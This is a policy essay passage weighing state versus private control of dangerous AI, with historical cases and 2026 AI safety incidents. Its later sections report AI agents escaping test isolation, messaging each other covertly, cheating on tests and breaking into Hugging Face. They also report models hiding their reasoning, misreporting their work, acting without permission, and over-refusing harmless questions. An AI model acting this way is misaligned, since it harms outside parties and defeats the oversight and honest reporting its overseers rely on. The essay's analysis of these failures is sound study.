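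Screening has already faced one serious challenge from AI. In 2023, a team led by the Microsoft scientists Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins. They designed more than 70,000 variants but made none in a laboratory. Suppliers' screening software missed many of them. The team privately told the software's makers and the US government, then worked with screening companies and DNA suppliers on a fix. By the time the team published in *Science* in October 2025, the improved software was catching about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work like the originals. The team left the sensitive details out of the article and gave them to a non-profit that vets researchers who ask for access.

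Decentralised defence worked well here. Private researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and competing companies fixed it together without a government order. But about 3 percent of the most worrying variants still got through, and nobody could make a supplier install the repair or even screen its orders. AI has improved since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on tests that include evading screening. The software will therefore need repeated repairs, and a legal requirement to screen would make each repair much more useful.

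#### Early detection

Cases in a new outbreak may double every three days. At that rate, a warning 30 days sooner would come when about a thousandth as many people had caught the disease.

Health agencies look for outbreaks by collecting doctors' reports and testing sewage. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also works with private companies to test volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft. Most tests are for particular diseases. Broader genetic sequencing can reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more. Monitoring is a public good, so governments pay for most of it.

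#### Protective equipment and clean air

Masks and air filters can work against a new airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Individuals can buy them without permission, so they fit Buterin's programme especially well. But people tend to buy too few until an outbreak begins, when supplies may run short. The US government distributed millions of masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid arrived.

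Clean air protects even people who take no precautions. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings. Owners can ignore it unless a local building code adopts it.

#### Vaccines

In 2020, companies helped by billions of dollars in government orders took about 11 months to get from the published genetic sequence of the Covid virus to the first widely authorised vaccines. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days.

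Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late on its own. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would become a billion in 90 days. If masks, clean air and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 30 days, cases would grow only about tenfold in 100 days, and a vaccine could still protect most people.

This layer depends heavily on the state, which can also weaken it. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the fastest kinds to design. Other governments are spending more. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

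### Can defenders cope with many threats at once?

The sharpest dispute over these defences is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence that its developers wrongly trust wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replied that such an attack would probably be less clean and less complete if people had prepared.

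Buterin wants defence to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves" (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). He argues that surveillance by one dominant power would not work in a world of rival states, and that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack. To the objection that protecting buildings takes too long, he replies that if the strongest AI in the AI 2027 scenario can cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

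The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* defends a state monopoly, partly by arguing that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats.

How fast the cost of defence grows depends on the kind of defence. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a group of related ones, but an air filter works against many. Suppose general protection costs *F*, specific countermeasures cost *v* for each pathogen, and there are *n* pathogens. The total is *F* + *vn*, which rises linearly with the number of pathogens. A vaccine against one disease does not need redesigning when another is spreading. If every combination of pathogens did need its own preparations, the total would rise exponentially, since ten pathogens can form 1,023 combinations.

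General protection, such as air filters and masks, can deal with some simultaneous outbreaks at little extra cost. For example, one airborne disease might spread from each patient to three other people, and another to two. If filters and masks prevented 70 percent of infections, those numbers would fall to 0.9 and 0.6, and both outbreaks would die out. A disease as contagious as measles would keep spreading. Filters would not stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and two outbreaks could overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with one.

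The essay is right that defence costs far more than attack, but a society can spend vastly more than a small group of terrorists. The cost of defence is better compared with the damage it prevents. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Spending $100 billion a year on protection would be worthwhile if it removed a yearly risk of about 0.6 percent of a pandemic that costly. A hostile state, with a large budget and its own laboratories, would be much harder to defend against.

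Kokotajlo accepts that defenders could defeat any particular biological attack if they had a trustworthy AI and enough time. But he objects that by then one project may be so far ahead that nobody else can build the defences, and he fears that even a six-month lead would be too much. Tom Davidson, another commenter, replies that six months matters little if an AI takeover and building defences both take years. Yudkowsky points out in the same discussion that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in preventive defences.

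Yudkowsky's point is the most damaging for the near future. Building defences as fast as Buterin describes depends on AI that can transform the physical economy. A terrorist might get useful help from a much weaker model, while ordinary builders still have to be paid to install the filters. Kokotajlo's objection matters more if the attacker is a superintelligence, but it does not support the essay's monopoly. He too worries about plans that rely on a single dominant AI, and he wants countries to govern AI development together.

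### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be another laboratory trial, with 2026 models and some participants who have laboratory training. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of leading written tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat found a fivefold uplift. They evidently think other obstacles would still stop many attackers.

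Researchers can test the defences as well. Inspectors could send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and publish the share each one catches. Health agencies could measure how long their monitoring takes to detect a simulated outbreak. Trials in schools and care homes could show how many infections clean air prevents, and governments could count how many buildings they equip with it in a year. Good results would support Buterin's view. If new models let most novices finish the laboratory tasks while screening and clean air performed poorly, the case for restricting access to those models would be much stronger.

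METR's plan allows a company to release a model between such trials and strengthen its safeguards if the next trial goes badly. A company cannot strengthen the safeguards on an open-weight model after releasing it, so the trial would have to come before the release.

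## What happens when governments control dangerous technology?

If a trial showed that a new model was too dangerous to publish, a government would probably have to enforce the restriction. Supporters of state control point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Opponents point to encryption, which the US government failed to contain in the 1990s. The Soviet biological weapons programme and a hacking tool stolen from an American intelligence agency show what can go wrong when the state itself holds the technology.

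| Case | Did control depend on a scarce material? | Could private actors do the same work? | Resemblance to generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Companies ran the plants under contract but could not have enforced the limits | Fair for training, which needs many chips; poor for finished models |
| Biological weapons | No | Drug companies have similar skills and equipment | Fair, because harmless and dangerous work look alike |
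| Encryption | No | Academics and companies matched the governments' work | Close for open-weight models |
| Software exploits | No | Security researchers find and repair similar flaws | Very close for secret model weights |

### Nuclear weapons

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Private owners had to give up their material in return for compensation. The act was also the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information about atomic energy, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

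Even this monopoly relied on private companies. The act let the commission hire contractors to run its plants, subject to frequent inspection, and directed it to distribute material for independent research. The monopoly was also short-lived. The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union did so in 1949, according to Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation*. After the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, extreme secrecy seemed pointless, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*, and in 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors.

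Efforts to limit the number of nuclear states lasted much longer. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that started one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa, one of the ten, later dismantled its arsenal.

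This success is partly due to the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, because inspectors can watch the plants that make them. A 1946 American plan for international control already relied on physical custody of the material instead of secrecy, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data.

Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, gives more weight to political choice in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite their poverty, so many richer countries could have done the same, but most decided against it. American and Soviet promises of protection reduced the need for a bomb, export controls made one harder to build, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made trying riskier.

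Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty was weak at first because France and China stayed out and inspectors could examine only what a government declared. Governments tightened the rules after India's nuclear test in 1974 and again after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. No private body could have offered military protection or imposed sanctions, so the treaty's history is the best evidence we have from the past that some controls require states.

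The system may now be weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and in May a third consecutive review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states have 12,187 warheads and keep at least 2,100 of them ready for rapid launch.

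AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Smuggling and more efficient training already weaken controls on chips, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's military position, whereas AI becomes useful gradually.

These are good reasons to expect that AI controls won't stop everyone, but imperfect controls can still cause useful delays. The nuclear comparison works best for training, because a frontier developer needs a large supply of chips, just as a bomb-maker needs an enrichment plant. It works badly for finished models, because every bomb needs its own uranium but a copy of a model needs nothing comparable. The treaty also works by persuading fewer than 200 governments, and nobody can negotiate with everyone who has downloaded a model.

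#### Accidents and false alarms

State ownership kept nuclear weapons out of private hands but did not make them safe. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell. Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes a government scientist who found that three of four safety devices on one bomb had failed, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that the crash turned the same kind of switch on the other bomb to "armed" but also broke its electrical contacts.

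The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. According to Reese, who compiled the cases for a military medical course, only two spread nuclear material widely, one in Spain and one in Greenland.

False alarms could have done far more damage. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when states came close to using nuclear weapons. In 1979 a training tape made American warning systems show a Soviet attack, and a faulty computer chip caused another alarm seven months later. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false.

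Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals repeatedly prevented disaster, often by breaking the rules. Central control was also weaker than it looked. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that four Soviet submarines had authority to launch a nuclear attack without further orders during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly broke it for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that the Soviet programme far exceeded any other known one.

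In April 1979 an accident in the Soviet biological weapons programme released anthrax spores from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. A maintenance worker had removed an air filter, and nobody replaced it before production resumed. At least 66 people died, according to UTMB, a medical university in Texas, while the National Security Archive puts the toll at 68 or more. More people would have died if the wind had not carried the spores away from the city centre.

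Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The military didn't tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues established the cause in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant, and livestock had died farther along the same line.

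This accident killed more people than all of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 may also have come from a government laboratory. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before prosecutors could charge him.

Biological weapons need no scarce material. Anthrax occurs naturally, and a vaccine factory has much of the equipment needed to make a weapon from it. Inspectors therefore have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to watch, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not create an inspectorate. An AI treaty would face a similar problem with data centres. Without reliable inspections, countries that obeyed a ban could fall behind one that cheated.

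One advantage of state control was that President Nixon could end the American offensive biological weapons programme with a single decision in November 1969. That would have been impossible if thousands of private groups had owned the weapons. But a rival state may not do the same. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large programme using new genetic techniques.

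### Encryption

In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered how two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept the discovery secret until 1997, but academics in the United States independently worked out the same idea and published it in 1976. Secrecy therefore gave the British government a lead of only a few years.

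The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In the early 1990s it usually let companies export software only with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger machines. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had 2⁸⁸ times as many combinations, far too many to try.

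US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

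In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the government's access. Few people wanted the chip. The government lifted most of its export restrictions on encryption in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys those restrictions had required for exported software.

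Private experts understood encryption well enough to replace government work and find mistakes in it. Officials had also underestimated how much banks, shops and ordinary users would benefit from strong protection. But unlike frontier AI, encryption software did not depend on large data centres, which is partly why Leicht expects frontier AI to be easier to control. The failure to control encryption in the 1990s is strong evidence that a government cannot recall a published model, but much weaker evidence that it cannot control training. It also does not show that every technology officials fear will turn out to be mainly protective.

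### The stolen exploit

EternalBlue was a program for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program.

In May, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded money. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers combined EternalBlue with other techniques in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

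The NSA shared the blame with the many organisations that had failed to install Microsoft's repair. But if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to install the repair instead of two months. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher working outside government, stopped much of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the program checked before attacking.

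The leak of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit is the closest precedent for a government that holds a powerful AI model in secret, since a thief would need to copy the model's weights only once. A stolen model could be worse, because EternalBlue depended on flaws that Microsoft could fix, while someone with a capable hacking model could use it to look for new ones. A government with a monopoly on such models would therefore have to protect them better than the NSA protected its tools.

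### How a monopoly could change the state

These cases mostly involve accidents, leaks and broken promises. A government that controlled the best AI could also do things to its own citizens that governments have so far found difficult.

#### Surveillance and seizure of power

Mass surveillance used to require an enormous workforce. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers in 1989, or roughly one for every 60 people. AI drastically reduces the labour and cost of such monitoring, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Bostrom's imaginary system for spotting people preparing a massacre could just as easily spot people organising a protest.

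Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that obeyed whoever controlled them could remove this protection. They could also replace officers such as Petrov, whose doubts may have prevented a war.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats a gradual expansion of executive power as probably more plausible than a sudden coup, partly because it would not require AI agents to form their own coalition. An elected leader might use AI to watch opponents and control information while keeping the appearance of democracy.

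Some states guard against coups by dividing armed force among rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this idea to computing, but warns that it works only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. For example, if a president can override the courts, the legislature and data centre operators with one emergency order, the three provide much less protection against abuse than they seem to.

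#### Capture and political favours

Thierer's argument against nationalisation, published by the R Street Institute, relies heavily on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn described how a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually confuses the public interest with the interests of existing companies. Kahn later led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. He concluded that abolishing the board would help passengers most, and Congress abolished it.

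Thierer expects AI companies to seek similar protection from competitors. Officials could also use their control to punish opponents. The head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' jokes about President Trump. The Trump administration also used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. A government with similar influence over AI companies could press them to change their models' answers about politics.

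The airline example supports a narrower conclusion than Thierer draws. Congress stopped controlling fares and routes, but the government kept certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. Safety regulators can also become too close to companies. The US aviation authority let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Such capture is a serious risk for any AI regulator, but abolishing safety rules would not have prevented those crashes.

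### What officials do not know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and that no central planner can collect it all. A hospital technician may know that updating one scanner's software will break it. A software maintainer may know that an apparently minor flaw exposes thousands of other programs. By the time such details reach a ministry, they may be incomplete or out of date.

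Centralized decisions are especially dangerous when people fear telling their superiors the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government took grain on the basis of those reports. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. The government's mistake affected the whole country, and critics could not safely correct it.

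AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025) applies a similar argument to modern threats. It notes that mass surveillance did not prevent terrorist attacks in Boston and Paris, and that China suppressed early information about Covid while private companies elsewhere developed vaccines. This evidence is incomplete, because the successful attacks do not show how many others surveillance stopped, and the companies relied on government orders for their vaccines. But the paper's warning about suppressed information fits both Sverdlovsk and the Chinese famine.

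Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, adds that officials often lack technical expertise, process information poorly and react slowly. Zhang draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who objected in 1969 to comparing a flawed market with an ideal government. By that reasoning, a company's failure to control a risk does not show that officials would do better. Rules also have drawbacks. Zhang argues that China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to eliminate all risk, which is impossible, and so encourage them to make chatbots that refuse harmless questions.

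Demsetz's test also applies to people who compare flawed officials with an ideal market. Zhang expects competition to make companies reduce risks voluntarily, especially when users can see the improvement. Customers may reward a chatbot for making fewer mistakes, but they are unlikely to notice whether it would help someone build a weapon. Governments also have some information that companies lack, such as secret intelligence about terrorists and hostile states.

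The knowledge objection is strongest against governments that try to manage every use of AI. A ministry could not sensibly decide how each hospital should repair its computers. It needs much less local knowledge to forbid the theft of model weights or require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Even a narrow rule can be misguided, though, as when the US government ordered Fable 5 offline because of an ability that weaker models already had.

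### Can institutions make state control safer?

One reply to these criticisms is that private power can be just as dangerous, and nobody elects a company's chief executive. Governments and companies can also reinforce each other's power. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues imagined the three largest AI companies collecting huge amounts of data and selling it to a government, which then used it for surveillance. Private ownership of the companies would not protect citizens from this.

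Another reply is that voters, courts and legislatures can correct an elected government. In 1975 a US Senate committee exposed decades of illegal spying on Americans, and three years later Congress created a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. The economist Amartya Sen argued that major famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because free newspapers report hunger and governments fear losing elections. China's famine is therefore much better evidence against dictatorship than against control by a democratic government.

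Secrecy weakens these checks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the surveillance court had secretly approved the collection of most Americans' phone records. Voters could not object to a programme they did not know about. A government AI project would probably be secret too, because officials would want to stop rivals from getting the model's weights or learning what it can do.

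Past failures can also lead to better institutions. In the late 1960s, after several nuclear accidents, American officials adopted a much stricter standard. It limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million per year for the whole arsenal. But not all the weapons met it. According to the National Security Archive, experts in the mid-1970s found four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, and years later they were still worried about all four.

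Nuclear officials had time to improve because their early accidents did not destroy a city. They also had investigators who could examine the wreckage and criticise the designs. A secret AI project would need similar criticism from people whose careers did not depend on its success. If Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, officials might have no chance to learn from it.

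### How likely is the state to cause a catastrophe?

History shows that *s*, the yearly risk from the controlling state, is above zero, but provides little evidence of its size. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war, or by accident, in the 81 years since 1945. Even if the risk had been 3.6 percent every year, the world would have had about a one in 20 chance of getting through those years unharmed.

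The near-launches suggest a rough range for the risk of nuclear use. The following table shows this risk if each of the 13 incidents identified by Lewis and colleagues had the same chance of ending in nuclear use, with the incidents spread over the 41 years from 1962 to 2002.

| Chance that an incident ends in nuclear use | Average yearly risk | Chance of getting through all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 88% |
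| 5% | 1.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 25% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The incidents were not equally dangerous, governments may have hidden others, and a single explosion might not have led to a wider war. The figures also cover several rival states, so they do not show how much danger a monopoly adds. Letting companies own nuclear weapons would not have ended the rivalry and would probably have increased the danger.

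Sverdlovsk and EternalBlue are better evidence of harm that state secrecy made worse, but neither came close to the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic.

During the twentieth century, at least five governments caused the deaths of about a million or more people under their rule through political violence or famine: the Ottoman Empire, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Communist China and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. If the world had about 100 states on average during the century, that is roughly one such government for every 2,000 years of rule, or 0.05 percent per state per year.

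This estimate is very crude. It counts each government once, however many people it killed. It also mixes democracies with dictatorships, although all five governments had few effective checks on their power. None of them had AI that could monitor a whole population or replace reluctant soldiers. None killed 15 percent of the world's population, so the record contains no example of a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale.

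This history is compatible with a yearly *s* of anywhere from a few hundredths of a percent to a few percent for a catastrophe of a million deaths. On the model's earlier assumptions, if *s* is at the bottom of that range, a monopoly is safer than a million holders unless dispersed defenders stop about 99.95 percent of attempts. If *s* is 3 percent, the defenders need to stop only 97 percent. A monopoly's risk could also change over time, because a government that is trustworthy when it takes control might later have a leader who is not.

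## Do private developers restrain themselves?

Government failings are a reason for private control only if companies manage the risks better. Some opponents of state control expect companies to do so, because competition and fear of scandal should push developers towards safer products. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up sales for safety reasons. But models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

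### What a developer gains and what it risks

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend six months testing it first. Releasing it now would bring an extra $10 billion in profit but add a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $2 trillion. The expected harm is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But if the developer's assets are worth $100 billion, no court can collect more than that. Its expected liability is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it can expect to gain $9 billion by releasing early.

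Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the example, early release does society more expected harm than good if the chance of an accident is above 0.5 percent, because 0.5 percent of $2 trillion equals the extra profit. The threat of losing everything deters the developer only above 10 percent. Between those two figures, a developer that cared only about money would release early even though society would be better off if it waited. Real cases are less clear because users also benefit from getting a model sooner. If they gained another $15 billion, early release would be worth a 1 percent risk.

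People who run AI companies have reasons besides money to be careful. They would suffer in a catastrophe too, and some founded or joined their companies because they feared one. But competition can turn that fear into a reason to hurry. A manager who expects a less careful company to build the same model within months may think waiting would lose customers without making anyone safer. Amodei's condition that China join any global pause reflects the same problem.

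### Restraint that cost money

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its internal development to be safe as well as its products.

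The decision shows that a company's own tests can lead it to shelve a valuable product. It is weaker evidence that companies will act on dangers their customers never notice. Few businesses want an assistant that misreports its own work, so shelving the model also protected OpenAI's reputation with buyers. The delay was also short, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

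Anthropic gave better evidence of restraint in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The same skill made the model both dangerous and valuable, so Anthropic could have sold it widely.

In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Amodei listed the Mythos delay among Anthropic's costly safety decisions, along with strict biological filters, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for SB 53, California's AI safety law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that other considerations compelled it to make several of them.

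### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents on isolated computers without internet access and intended most of them to work separately. The agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and then a way to reach the internet. They searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, and some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

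The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the problem did not learn how significant this was |
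| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed the software store | Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| From 10 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible |
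| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to them |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. None of this improved their test scores, and most of the agents had already obtained the required answers by cheating. OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded models for similar workarounds, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

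OpenAI had better protections in ChatGPT than in the test. When its staff later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and controls, attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. Removing some safeguards from such a test makes sense, because the aim is to learn what a model can do, but there was much less reason to leave out monitoring. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. As the example of the early release would suggest, the company had protected its paying customers better than it had protected outsiders from its research.

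OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It isolated its test computers more strictly and extended its monitoring. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. It also delayed the first Astra model by several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. In early August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in that model, and it stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

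These measures were costly, but OpenAI took most of them only after its models had harmed someone else. They were also brief. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August, but it restarted the run two days later under new safety and security requirements.

#### Similar failures elsewhere

Anthropic at first reacted differently, insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were sound enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet it had already disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. In each case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it online.

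Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records. Staff came across the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is to Anthropic's credit, but the company might not have found the fourth case so soon if METR had not been about to look.

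Government testers have also had trouble containing models. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic and OpenAI models, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions. They included attempts to create false identities online and insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Moving such tests from a company to a public agency would not, by itself, contain the models.

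### What outsiders and employees report

Anthropic rates the dangers of its own models in regular Risk Reports. In August it raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

Three METR researchers examined the misalignment rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That reason will stop applying as the models improve, and the researchers gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling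 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) but did not. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a later study, published in November, of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But according to that study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying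 that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to publish its main conclusions. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but it means that customers and investors have to take METR's word for much of its assessment.

Some of the sharpest warnings come from inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said unreleased models had become very hard to contain or control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

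OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Readers cannot check anonymous claims about secret models, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But Anthropic's head of alignment research had written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

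One option under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models internal. Criminals then couldn't use them unless someone stole the weights, but internal models can still do harm. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Exclusive use of such a system would also bring a company closer to the private power that Smith fears.

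#### Promises that companies can change

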